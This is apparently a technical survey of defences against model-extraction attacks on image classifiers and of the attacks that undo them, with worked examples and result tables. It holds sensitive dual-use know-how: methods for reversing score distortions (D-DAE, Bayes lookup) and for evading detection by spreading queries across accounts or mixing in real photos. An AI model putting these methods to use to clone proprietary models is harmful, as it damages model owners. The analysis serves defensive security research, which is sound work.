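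When the service gave up one percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10, GRAD² raised the clone's error rate from 9.0% to 16.4%, and MAD raised it to 12.6%. Neither had much effect when distortions were small. At an average L1 distortion of 0.1, the clone's error rate was 9.5% under GRAD² and 8.7% under MAD.

### A worked example

The calculation is easiest to follow in ModelGuard-W, because it uses nothing but the true scores. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, wanted altered scores that differ as much as possible from the true ones, measured by cross-entropy. The exact problem is hard to solve, so they exchanged the roles of the two lists. The service then minimises

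$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tilde y_k\log y_k$$

within the distortion allowance, while keeping the top class on top. This is a linear programme, meaning that both the sum and the limits are linear in $\tilde y$, and standard software finds the exact optimum.

Suppose the true scores are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship, and the allowance is 0.4. The logarithms of the scores are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. The service can move a total of 0.2 of probability, and has to decide where to take it from and where to put it:

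| Move 0.1 of probability | Change in the sum |
|---|---|
| from cat to dog | −0.13 |
| from cat to ship | −0.19 |
| from dog to ship | −0.07 |

Moving probability from cat to ship lowers the sum most, so the service moves all 0.2 that way and returns 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.3 for ship. The L1 distortion is 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.4, and cat still has the highest probability.

If the allowance were 0.6, the same move would give cat and ship 0.4 each, so the service would have to keep cat slightly ahead. With an allowance of about 0.73, all three scores would be nearly equal.

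A clone that reproduced the altered scores perfectly would still label this picture "cat". But clones make errors, and the top class's lead has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.2, so a smaller error is enough to change the clone's label. The altered scores also rank "ship" above "dog", though a cat looks more like a dog, which probably makes it harder for the clone to learn useful features.

Tang and colleagues compared the defences against KnockoffNets attackers who sent 50,000 photographs and trained on the scores as given. The table shows clone accuracy. No defence in it changed the top label, and each had a maximum L1 distortion of about 1.0.

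| Task | No defence | Reverse Sigmoid | MAD | ModelGuard-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 83.00% | 76.92% | 66.20% | 56.02% |
| 200 bird species | 71.28% | 57.71% | 49.90% | 32.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.96% | 62.80% | 59.37% | 53.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.32% | 84.86% | 83.61% | 75.06% |

ModelGuard-W reduced the clone's accuracy the most on every task. On birds, an attacker did better by ignoring the scores and training on only the top labels, which produced a clone with 49.10% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same label-only approach produced a clone with 83.51% accuracy, close to the undefended result.

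The defences had a much larger effect on a variant of JBDA that starts from 1,000 real images. On the 256 kinds of object, ModelGuard-W reduced the clones' accuracy from 63.16% to 4.88%, and MAD reduced it to 8.48%. EDM, the ensemble trained to disagree, had done little against JBDA. The difference probably arises because a JBDA attacker uses the half-trained clone to design the next queries, so distorted scores spoil the queries as well as the answers.

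Tang and colleagues designed ModelGuard-W assuming that the attacker makes little or no attempt to undo the changes, so these figures are its best case.

### Wrong answers only for unfamiliar inputs

All the methods above distort every answer, including those to honest customers. *D-ADD* argues that this limits their protection, because the distortion has to stay mild enough for customers to tolerate. A service that could recognise an attacker's queries could give completely wrong answers to those and answer the rest normally.

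Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) proposed such a defence in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. They observed that the KnockoffNets and JBDA attacks both send out-of-distribution inputs, on which the target model tends to be unsure. In their tests, a CIFAR-10 classifier's top score was usually high on ordinary test images but often much lower on queries from either attack.

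Adaptive Misinformation therefore compares the top score $y_{\max}$ with a threshold $\tau$. The service returns a blend of the target's scores $y$ and the scores $\hat f$ of a second network:

$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,\hat f,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(y_{\max}-\tau)}}.$$

With $\nu=1000$, the value used in the experiments, this is practically a switch. If the threshold is 0.70, an input with a top score of 0.71 gets almost exactly the true answer, and one with a top score of 0.69 gets almost exactly the second network's answer.

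The defender trains the second network to be wrong by rewarding it for giving the correct class a low score. Kariyappa and Qureshi argue that this network's answers reveal nothing about the true scores because it is separate from the target. MAD's answers reveal some information about the true scores because each answer is a blend that includes them. The defender also trains the target to give every class an equal score on a collection of unrelated images, which makes unfamiliar inputs easier to recognise.

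The defence lowered the clone's accuracy by up to 40% and the target's by less than 0.5%. On the dataset of 17 flower species, the clone was 14.3% accurate, not far above the 5.9% expected from guessing. Under MAD, with a target of similar accuracy, the clone reached 63.6%.

Customers who send blurred or difficult pictures can also get deliberately wrong answers. Raising the threshold catches more attack queries but also more of these customers' pictures. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which describes a label-only attack, reports that a CIFAR-10 target's accuracy fell from 91.56% to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at successively higher thresholds.

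### When the attacker's queries look normal

Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that Adaptive Misinformation depends on the attacker lacking realistic data. Like EDM, it gives mostly accurate answers to an attacker whose images resemble the customers'.

Mazeika and colleagues measured how much this matters. One group of attackers used ImageNet photographs that the researchers had chosen to match the target's classes. The other used images of different things, such as CIFAR-100 pictures to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. The researchers set each defence to lower the target's accuracy by one percentage point. As a baseline, they blended the true scores with an answer that put all the probability on a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows clone accuracy.

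| Task and queries | No defence | Random wrong class | Adaptive Misinformation | MAD | GRAD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, matching | 91.0% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, different | 89.8% | 87.8% | 87.3% | 84.9% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100, matching | 64.5% | 61.5% | 61.8% | 57.0% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, different | 55.5% | 49.1% | 52.4% | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| 200 birds, matching | 59.7% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 50.4% | 45.9% |
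| 200 birds, different | 58.7% | 46.2% | 35.3% | 44.6% | 42.1% |

Querying with bird photographs instead of images of other things barely helped the attacker copy the undefended bird classifier, but it made Adaptive Misinformation much less effective. The defense lowered the clone's accuracy by 23 points when the queries showed other things, but by only 13 or 14 when they showed birds. On CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by less than two points when the queries matched the classifier's task, hardly more than returning random wrong classes did.

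GRAD² lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 clones by about seven points whichever images the attacker used, because it distorts every answer and not only those to unusual queries. For the bird classifier, however, careful aim contributed less than half of the drop. Random wrong classes alone accounted for 8 of the 14 points GRAD² removed when the queries matched the classifier's training data, and for 12 or 13 of the 17 when they did not.

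Even artificial queries do not always leave the target unsure. In *Model-Guardian*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Adaptive Misinformation against attackers who generate their own images. The defence reduced the accuracy of DFME's CIFAR-10 clones only from 88.10% to 82.02%. The generator may well produce images that look strange to a person but that the target classifies with confidence. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but their result fits the design of Adaptive Misinformation's detector, which uses only the target's top score.

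### Recognising generated images

Model-Guardian, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, looks for signs that a computer made a query image. Image generators enlarge small patterns into full pictures, which leaves faint traces. To make the traces easier to find, the service passes each query through a fixed network and computes how changing each pixel would affect the network's output. This removes most of the picture's content. Three detectors, each trained on real images and on fakes from a different kind of generator, then examine the result. The service treats the query as malicious if any detector flags it.

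The service responds to flagged queries in two ways. It adds the same constant $r$ to every score and rescales:

$$\tilde y_k=\frac{y_k+r}{1+Kr}.$$

With ten classes and $r=0.5$, a completely certain answer becomes 0.25 for the top class and 0.083 for each of the others. The order of the classes stays the same, so a customer whose picture the detectors flag by mistake still gets the right label. The service also cuts off a user after 50,000 queries if more than half were malicious.

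Yang and colleagues tested the Model-Guardian defence against seven attacks that generate their own images, with budgets of 10 to 20 million queries. Without it, the strongest attack produced a CIFAR-10 clone with 94.02% accuracy. With it, no CIFAR-10 clone exceeded 15%, and random guessing gives 10%. The best clones on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet reached 9.64% and 14.41% under the defence, which did not change the target's own accuracy.

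A further test shows that most of this protection came from detection. The table gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 clones made by three of the attacks.

| Attack | No defence | Altered scores only | Detection and cut-off only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 88.10% | 53.53% | 15.22% | 11.81% |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02% | 61.15% | 17.94% | 14.93% |
| QUDA | 86.94% | 53.03% | 18.87% | 13.72% |

An attacker who planned to send 20 million queries and is cut off after 50,000 has sent only 0.25% of them. Few attacks of this type would work with so few. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use several accounts. Sending all 20 million queries would take 400 accounts at 50,000 each. An attacker could also add slightly more than one ordinary photograph for every generated image, which should keep the malicious share below half. The service would still alter the scores for the generated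 images, but anyone who knows $r$ can reverse that formula exactly.

The tests do not cover KnockoffNets, whose queries are real photographs without such traces. The defence offers little protection against an attacker who already has realistic photographs, because the service returns unaltered scores for anything its detectors accept. Honest customers who upload AI-generated pictures could also receive altered scores, since the service cannot distinguish their pictures from an attacker's.

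### Distorting the scores without changing a label

*ADS-C*, published in July 2026, assumes that the attacker has realistic data. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a method designed to stop people from training a language model on another model's output.

The defender first trains a small proxy network to stand in for the clone. Using some images kept aside for the purpose, the defender works out which small change in the proxy's weights would make it agree less with the target. The defender then makes two copies of the proxy, one shifted slightly in that direction and the other shifted the opposite way. For each query and each class $k$, the service compares the scores of the worse copy, $p_k^+$, and the better copy, $p_k^-$:

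$$\Delta_k=\frac{\log p_k^{+}-\log p_k^{-}}{2h},$$

where $h$ is the size of the shift. If the worse copy gives "ship" a higher score than the better copy does, then training a clone to expect ships should make it worse. The service therefore raises the score for "ship". It adds $\lambda\Delta_k$ to the logarithm of every score and rescales, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the defence.

Applying this distortion directly to a classifier harms the service more than the attacker. With $\lambda=0.5$ on CIFAR-100, the target lost 12.2 points of accuracy and the clone only 5.9. The distortion doesn't depend on how confident the target is, so it easily changes the predicted label when the target is unsure. Each changed label counts as a full error for the customer but does little to mislead the clone, because the top two classes already had nearly equal scores.

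*ADS-C* solves this by limiting the strength separately for each input. Let $g_j$ be the lead of the top class over class $j$, measured as the difference between the logarithms of their scores, and let $c_j$ be the rate at which class $j$ catches up as $\lambda$ increases. The strength can be no more than

$$\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{g_j-0.05}{c_j}.$$

If a class trails the top class by 4 and gains 10 for every unit of $\lambda$, it would catch up at $\lambda = 0.4$. The service stops at 0.395, where the top class still leads by 0.05. If the lead is already below 0.05, the service does not change the scores. The top label therefore never changes.

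In the tests, the attacker had all the target's training images but not their labels, and sent each image to the target once. That took 50,000 queries for each CIFAR classifier and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class task. The table shows the accuracy of clones trained on the scores as the target returned them.

| Task | Target, with or without defence | Clone, no defence | Clone, *ADS-C* |
|---|---|---|---|
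| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | 81.44% | 51.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 47.34% | 29.95% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.07% | 47.84% | 34.51% |

The clones also became less faithful. On CIFAR-10, their agreement with the target fell from 83% to 52%.

These are large effects for a defence that doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy, and they do not depend on unusual queries. But the attacker was not strong. Its clone of the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier was only 81% accurate even with every training image, while Jagielski and colleagues reached 93% with the same images and only 4,000 queries. The *ADS-C* clones were small networks trained for a short time, without the usual flipped and shifted copies of each image. A clone trained only on the top labels was 81.55% accurate with or without the defence.

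The distortion also makes the scores much less useful to customers who rely on them. At the setting that *ADS-C* recommends for CIFAR-100, the L1 distortion averages more than 1.1, slightly above the limit in the comparison by Tang and colleagues. A change that large can reduce the top score of a nearly certain answer to about 0.43.

*ADS-C* argues that its distortion would be hard to remove because it depends on a hidden proxy and varies by input. The experiments did not include an attacker who tries to estimate and subtract the distortion.

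## How do informed attackers recover the true scores?

A service usually distorts its scores by a fixed procedure. An attacker who knows the procedure can run it on other scores and learn to work backwards from a distorted score to the true one. This needs no extra queries to the service, because the attacker does it on their own computers.

Tang and colleagues tested recovery on clones of a classifier that recognizes 256 kinds of object. Against MAD, a realistic attack raised the clone's accuracy from 66% to 80%, compared with 83% for a clone of the undefended model. The same attack failed against ModelGuard-W. The attacks that worked against it used the target's true scores, which a real attacker does not have.

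### Working backwards from an altered answer

ModelGuard-W makes a good example because its rule is simple. With three classes and a distortion allowance of 0.4, the service normally moves 0.2 of probability from the most likely class to the least likely one. An attacker who knows this can apply the rule to many possible lists of scores and record the results:

| True scores (cat, dog, ship) | Returned scores |
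|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.25 |
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 |

Suppose the service returns (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). Only one row matches, so the attacker recovers the true scores, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and trains the clone on them as if there were no defence.

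If the service returns (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), two rows match and the attacker cannot tell which is right. Their average is (0.70, 0.15, 0.15). The cat score is exact and the dog and ship scores are each off by 0.10, so the L1 error is 0.2, half the original distortion. If the attacker also knows that the target gives (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) three times as often as (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), a weighted average gives (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which is closer to the true scores in most cases.

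Tang and colleagues state the general rule. If $p$ is the service's distortion procedure and $\tilde y$ the answer it returned, the best estimate of the true scores is

$$r(\tilde y)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y \mid p(y)=\tilde y\,\bigr],$$

the average of all the score lists that would produce $\tilde y$, weighted by how common they are. Statisticians call this the Bayes estimator. It is best in the sense that it has the smallest expected squared error. If $m$ is this average and $g$ is any other guess, then, over the matching lists,

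$$\mathbb{E}\|y-g\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|y-m\|^2+\|m-g\|^2 .$$

Guessing $m$ makes the last term zero. The other term measures how widely the matching lists are spread, and no recovery method can reduce it. A distortion therefore resists recovery only if it gives the same answer for very different score lists.

Reverse Sigmoid does not hide the true scores well, even though each answer it returns could come from many different true scores. In the earlier two-class example, a returned score of 0.85 could come from a true score of about 0.906 or 0.999. If the two are equally common, the attacker's estimate is about 0.95, which is within 0.05 of either true score, while the returned score is off by 0.06 or 0.15.

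If the service draws random distortion afresh each time, the attacker first averages repeated answers and then works backwards from the average.

### Training a network to undo the distortion

With 256 classes, there are too many possible sets of scores to list, but a neural network can learn from examples how to turn altered scores back into the true ones. Tang and colleagues note that the researchers who proposed Reverse Sigmoid had already explored this for attackers who know the defence. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to attackers who must first find out which defence the service uses.

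The D-DAE attack has four steps:

1. The attacker trains several small classifiers on public images and applies known defences to their scores. Since the attacker owns these stand-in models, they have both the true and the altered version of every answer.
2. The attacker trains a detector to recognise each defence from the altered answers.
3. For the defence in use, the attacker trains a second network, the restorer, to turn altered scores back into true ones.
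4. The attacker queries the target, runs its answers through the restorer and trains the clone on the results.

The restorer learns from the stand-ins which true scores are common. If the stand-ins often confuse cats with ships and the target confuses cats with dogs, the restorer will convert an ambiguous answer to the wrong scores. Small stand-ins trained on other data may also be less confident than the target, so the restorer may train on few examples of the confident answers it will have to restore.

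*Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes an attack with the same two parts, detection and recovery. In tests on five datasets against four defences, the attack improved clone accuracy by up to 82.42%. The paper also reports promising results against unknown defences on commercial services run by Microsoft Azure and Face++.

In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach from confidence scores to encoders, networks that turn an image into a long list of numerical features from which customers build their own classifiers. Restorers designed for short lists of scores do not suit these longer lists, so the researchers used a different kind of network. Their detector identified the defence with more than 99% accuracy, and recovery improved the accuracy of existing attacks by up to 24.63%. They report that the attack also helped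 when the service used a defence that was missing from the attacker's collection.

### Looking up the true scores

Tang and colleagues proposed a more direct method, the Bayes attack. The attacker builds a huge table like the one above that pairs every possible true answer with its altered version. For each answer from the service, the attacker finds all the entries whose altered version nearly matches it and averages their true versions.

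A complete table is impossible to compute, so Tang and colleagues used a smaller one in their experiments and called this the partial Bayes attack. They looked up each answer separately instead of the whole set of queries at once, and they filled the table only with score lists close to those the target had produced.

They compared this with their own version of D-DAE, which left out the detector because they assumed the attacker already knew the defence. They trained twenty small stand-in models on some of the attacker's photographs with their original labels, then used the models to produce a million pairs of true and altered answers. The restorer, a three-layer network, learned from these pairs. In a variant called D-DAE+, the same kind of restorer learned from the partial Bayes table instead.

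The table shows the accuracy of KnockoffNets clones after 50,000 queries. Without a defence, the clones were 83.00% accurate on objects and 71.28% on birds.

| Task | Defence | No recovery | D-DAE | D-DAE+ | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | Reverse Sigmoid | 76.92% | 80.76% | 81.67% | 82.81% |
| | MAD | 66.20% | 80.16% | 81.62% | 82.80% |
| | Adaptive Misinformation | 76.22% | 77.38% | 77.52% | 82.78% |
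| | ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 50.97% | 73.16% | 80.83% |
| 200 bird species | Reverse Sigmoid | 57.71% | 61.41% | 68.93% | 71.35% |
| | MAD | 49.90% | 60.94% | 69.16% | 71.16% |
| | Adaptive Misinformation | 52.09% | 39.09% | 53.43% | 71.61% |
| | ModelGuard-W | 32.14% | 23.11% | 58.97% | 67.69% |

D-DAE regained 14 of the 17 percentage points that the object clone had lost to MAD, and 11 of the bird clone's 21. Against Reverse Sigmoid, it regained 4 of 6 points on objects and 4 of 14 on birds. In all four cases, the attacker did better by restoring the scores than by training on the top labels alone, which gave 72.47% on objects and 49.10% on birds.

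Partial Bayes almost completely undid three of the four defences and regained most of the accuracy lost to ModelGuard-W. The clones' fidelity also recovered. The most faithful clone of the undefended object classifier agreed with its target on 87.94% of test images, compared with 85.00% under ModelGuard-W and at least 87.66% under the other three defences.

Recovery was less effective for the JBDA variant that builds its queries from 1,000 real images. Under MAD, partial Bayes raised the accuracy of its object clone from 8.48% to 36.26%, still far below the 63.16% it reached without a defence. This may be because small errors in the recovered scores also degrade JBDA's later queries. An attacker with enough photographs would choose KnockoffNets anyway.

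### How the lookup table used the true scores

The partial Bayes results depend on help that no real attacker would have, because Tang and colleagues built the table from the true scores that the attacker is trying to find. For each of the 50,000 queries, they drew 20 random score lists around the target's true scores, which makes a million entries.

Tang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the attacker is not told which entries belong to which image, and that the random lists are not too close to the true ones. The second argument is weak for tasks with many classes. At their settings, a true score of 0.70 in the 256-class task produces random scores with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so about two thirds fall between 0.69 and 0.71. In a ten-class task, the standard deviation is about 0.05.

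The first point may not help much either, because an altered answer with 256 numbers is so specific that it will often match only the entries that came from its own image. Averaging those entries recovers the true scores almost exactly.

The results for Adaptive Misinformation suggest that this did happen. When the target has low confidence about an input, this defence returns almost only a separate network's wrong answer, which leaves an attacker practically nothing to work backwards from. Partial Bayes still produced clones as accurate as those of the undefended model, probably because the table matched each wrong answer to the image that produced it. D-DAE+ used the same table to train its restorer, but the restorer had to learn a general rule, and it improved the clones by little more than one point.

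For Reverse Sigmoid and MAD, D-DAE+ came within about two and a half points of partial Bayes. Those distortions seem to follow a rule that a network can learn to reverse.

The partial Bayes figures are best read as only a rough ceiling on what recovery could achieve, since Tang and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete table can bias the estimates. D-DAE is the more realistic test, though it still requires an attacker who can reproduce the defence's calculations.

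### Is ModelGuard-W safe from recovery?

Against ModelGuard-W, D-DAE lowered clone accuracy by 5 points on objects and 9 on birds, while D-DAE+ raised it by 17 and 27 points. The two attacks used the same kind of restorer and differed only in the examples it learned from. The altered answers must therefore still contain much of the information in the true scores, and the attacker using D-DAE lacked suitable examples for extracting it.

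A determined attacker might obtain better examples by training a first clone on the top labels, which ModelGuard-W never changes, and using it as the stand-in. On the object task, that clone would be about 72% accurate, and its scores would probably be closer to the target's than those of a small model trained on something else. The attacker could also build a lookup table around the returned answers, since the true scores must lie within the distortion limit. Tang and colleagues did not test either method.

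Until someone does, the label-only clones are the most accurate that a realistic attacker gets in their experiments when using KnockoffNets against ModelGuard-W. ModelGuard-W still lowers that attacker's best result by 11 points on objects and 22 on birds, but the lowest figures in the table apply only to an attacker who overlooks the labels.

On CIFAR-10, where label-only clones come close to the undefended result, recovery has little left to gain.

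Greater distortion would make recovery harder, but it would also give customers less accurate scores. Tang and colleagues varied the L1 distortion limit and found that Reverse Sigmoid, MAD and ModelGuard-W withstood partial Bayes only when the limit was large, for example above 1.5 out of a possible 2. They also developed ModelGuard-S, which groups similar answers together to resist recovery.

### QUEEN

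*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence that alters the classifier's scores so that they push a clone's training in the wrong direction. Clones did no better than random guessing when the attacker used the altered scores as given, but the defence was much less effective when the attacker restored the original scores or ignored the altered ones.

QUEEN first identifies dangerous queries. It places the target's internal features for each image on a plane, where images of the same class form a cluster. In a test on handwritten digits, images near the centre of a cluster made better training data than images near its edge. QUEEN therefore treats the central area of each cluster as sensitive and records how much of it the queries have covered. Queries in this area receive true scores until the covered share passes a threshold, after which the service starts to return reversed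 scores. Queries outside the area receive scores shifted towards an unrelated class, but with the same top label.

To reverse the scores, the defender needs to guess what the clone currently predicts. QUEEN uses the average prediction of several small models, $\bar y$, and returns

$$\tilde y = 2\bar y - y .$$

A training step changes the clone's logits in proportion to the difference between the scores it receives and its own scores, $\bar y$. That difference is $y-\bar y$ for the true scores $y$ and $(2\bar y-y)-\bar y=\bar y-y$ for the reversed scores, so the reversed scores move the logits by the same amount in the opposite direction.

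Suppose the target gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and ship, and the small models average (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). QUEEN returns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3). A clone that gives cat 0.5 would learn to raise that score to 0.7 if it saw the true scores, but instead it learns to lower it to 0.3. If the formula produces a negative score, the service returns the valid list of scores that points in the most similar direction.

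Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested QUEEN against the same kinds of attack that Tang and colleagues used, again with 50,000 KnockoffNets queries. The table shows clone accuracy. Every column after the second is for a service that uses QUEEN.

| Task | No defence | Scores as given | Labels only | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.42% | 10.00% | 81.17% | 78.21% | 84.24% |
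| CIFAR-100 | 66.74% | 1.0% | 53.47% | 58.37% | 56.45% |
| 256 kinds of object | 83.57% | 0.39% | 69.41% | 66.26% | 72.44% |

The accuracies in the third column match random guessing, which suggests that the clones gave every image the same label. Any attacker who tried such a clone on a few pictures would see that it had failed. The attacker could then keep only the top labels, which would raise the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy from 10% to 81%, without knowing which defence was in use. A clone trained on an undefended model's labels reached 83.78%, so QUEEN reduced the clone's accuracy by less than 3 points against this simple attack. It also lowered the target's own accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on these tasks.

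Their bird clones show the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 0.5% to 70.19% with D-DAE. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones because the undefended bird clone was 80.79% accurate, almost 10 points more than in Tang and colleagues' experiments, although both teams used the same network design and collection of photographs.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN offers limited protection if the attacker can restore the correct top class. They argue that such attacks take a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many stand-in models. But QUEEN needs small stand-in models too, and training ten of them for CIFAR-10 took the defender 94 seconds. D-DAE may need larger ones, but the extra computation is unlikely to discourage someone who wants to copy a valuable model.

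The QUEEN paper also cites a theorem from the ModelGuard paper that no recovery method can reduce the error below a limit set by how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. The theorem applies to every defence, including those that recovery defeats, so it does not show how well QUEEN resists recovery unless that uncertainty is measured. The QUEEN paper does not provide that measurement.

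An attacker could also try to recover the true scores by rearranging the formula as $y=2\bar y-\tilde y$. In the example, twice (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) minus (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) gives the true scores, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The attacker does not know $\bar y$ but could estimate it with small models of their own. Any error in that estimate would double in the recovered scores, and the formula would not exactly recover the true scores from answers that QUEEN had adjusted to avoid negative scores. The experiments did not include this attack.

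The QUEEN experiments also repeated the D-DAE attack on ModelGuard-W. The clone's accuracy on objects rose from 53.37% to 68.31%, whereas Tang and colleagues had found a drop. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 74.88% to 64.73%. The attack's success evidently depends heavily on how the attacker trains the restorer. In both studies, though, the attacker would have made a better object clone from the labels alone.

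### Defences from 2025 and 2026

*Neural Honeytrace* is a newer method that alters scores, and its researchers tested it against both D-DAE and partial Bayes. It is designed to make clones identifiable rather than inaccurate. When a query resembles one of the owner's secret images, the service shifts the scores towards a chosen class and sometimes changes the label. A clone trained on these answers tends to put the secret images in that class, which serves as a watermark. The owner can later check a suspected copy for the watermark by sending it those images.

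On CIFAR-10, the KnockoffNets clone was 83.23% accurate and put 65.00% of the secret watermark images in the owner's class. With partial Bayes, its accuracy rose to 85.81%, and the share of watermark images in the owner's class fell to 53.20%. With D-DAE instead, accuracy fell to 61.08% and that share rose to 77.40%. *Neural Honeytrace* shows that a watermark can survive recovery, but the clone still works, and an owner cannot test a copy that the attacker keeps private.

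*ADS-C*, the July 2026 defence with a hidden proxy network, cites D-DAE as evidence that attackers can reverse fixed distortions. Its own distortion varies from input to input, but that is not enough to stop attackers from reversing it. MAD's distortion also depends on the input, and D-DAE regained most of the accuracy that the object clone had lost because of MAD.

However, the attacker in that test could reproduce MAD's calculations. *ADS-C* would be harder to reverse if the attacker could not imitate its proxy, but someone with similar images could train their own proxy and test how closely the distortions agree. Whenever the defence distorts an answer as far as its rule allows, the top class also scores about 5% higher than the runner-up, and an attacker who saw that ratio repeatedly might easily recognise the defence.

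An attacker can't recover the true scores from answers that have no connection to them. *D-ADD* returns a random label to accounts it flags as malicious. These labels are equally compatible with every possible true answer, so averaging them reveals nothing about the image. *D-ADD* therefore depends on its detector, not on how well it disguises the scores, and an attacker would instead try to look like an ordinary customer.

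### Testing against the right attacker

Research on adversarial examples went through a similar cycle of defences and stronger attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose creators had tried to test them against adaptive attackers. Those tests had missed the weaknesses, often because they reused general attacks. The researchers concluded that each defence needs to be tested with an attack designed around its mechanism.

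By that standard, D-DAE's failure against ModelGuard-W is weak evidence that ModelGuard-W is safe. D-DAE trains the same kind of restorer for every defence and doesn't use the simple rule by which ModelGuard-W moves probability between classes. A tailored attack would start from that rule, as the toy table does. For QUEEN, it would start from the reversal formula.

Some defences fail against much simpler attackers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) studies antidistillation sampling, the language-model defence from which *ADS-C* derives. Antidistillation sampling alters a model's text to make it poor training material for another model. In the original tests, the attacker sent each prompt once and trained on the response.

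The altered text often contained repetitive passages. When Libon and colleagues deleted these before training, the copy became significantly more accurate than in the original tests. This required no extra queries and no knowledge of the defence. They recommend that tests place no limit on what attackers do on their own computers, but set separate limits on the number of queries and the number of different inputs. For example, an attacker with 10,000 photographs and a limit of 50,000 queries could run a smoothing attack using five copies of every photograph. A test with one query per image would miss this attack.

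## Can the scores be coarsened until there is nothing to recover?

An attacker can reverse a distortion only if different true scores lead to different answers. A service can prevent this by coarsening its scores, which means giving the same answer for a group of similar score lists. Tang and colleagues built a defence that does this, ModelGuard-S, and even their strongest attacks recovered little from it. It cut the accuracy of the best bird-species clone from 71% to 56%, but for a ten-class classifier the drop was only from 88% to 85%. Coarsening leaves the top label intact, and labels are often enough to train a good clone.

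### Why merged answers cannot be separated

Suppose a two-class service returns 0.7 whenever its true top score lies between 0.6 and 0.8. An attacker who knows this rule still can't tell 0.62 from 0.79, because both return 0.7. If every value in the range is equally common, the best guess is 0.7, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 0.058. Repeating the query or building a bigger lookup table does not reduce this error.

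Tang and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind. Let $Y$ be the true scores for $N$ queries to a model with $C$ classes, and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's estimates. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y-Y\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2h}{NC}\right),$$

where $h$ is the conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the true scores remain once the attacker has seen the answers. If a wide range of true scores fits the answers, $h$ is large. If the answers reveal the scores exactly, $h$ is minus infinity and the limit is zero.

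The proof has three steps:

1. The best estimate is the average of all the true scores that fit the answers. The smallest possible error is therefore the sum of the variances of the $NC$ scores around that average.
2. That sum is at least $NC$ times the determinant of the covariance matrix raised to the power $1/NC$, because an arithmetic mean is never smaller than a geometric mean.
3. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the most entropy. An entropy of $h$ therefore requires a determinant of at least $e^{2h}/(2\pi e)^{NC}$, and putting this into the second step gives the formula.

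The two-class example has one unknown number, spread evenly over a range of width 0.2, so $h=\ln 0.2$. The formula gives a squared error of at least $0.2^2/17.08=0.0023$, and the true minimum is 0.0033. Halving the range would divide both by four.

As written, the formula gives a limit of zero for real scores. The scores sum to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and the entropy of all $C$ together is minus infinity. Leaving out one score and counting $C-1$ instead of $C$ fixes this.

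A more serious gap is that the theorem covers only an attacker who works from the answers alone, while a real attacker also knows which images produced them. The attacker can still find where two scores are equal, for example, by altering an image until its label flips. The limit also applies to errors in the clone's scores, not its labels, so a clone that gives "cat" 0.99 where the target gives it 0.70 has a large score error but the right label.

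### How ModelGuard-S groups the answers

ModelGuard-S keeps a list of stored answers for each class, and the owner sets a limit on the L1 distortion. For each query, the service computes the true scores and goes to the list for the top class. If no answer on that list is within the limit, it adds the true scores to the end. It then returns the first answer within the limit. Because each class has its own list, the top label never changes.

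Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the list for "cat" is empty. Four queries arrive, all with cat as the top class:

| True scores (cat, dog, ship) | What the service does | Returned scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | stores them as the first answer | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | finds the first answer at distance 0.2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | finds the first answer too far away, at 0.4, and stores a second | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
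| 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 | finds the first answer at distance 0.24 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

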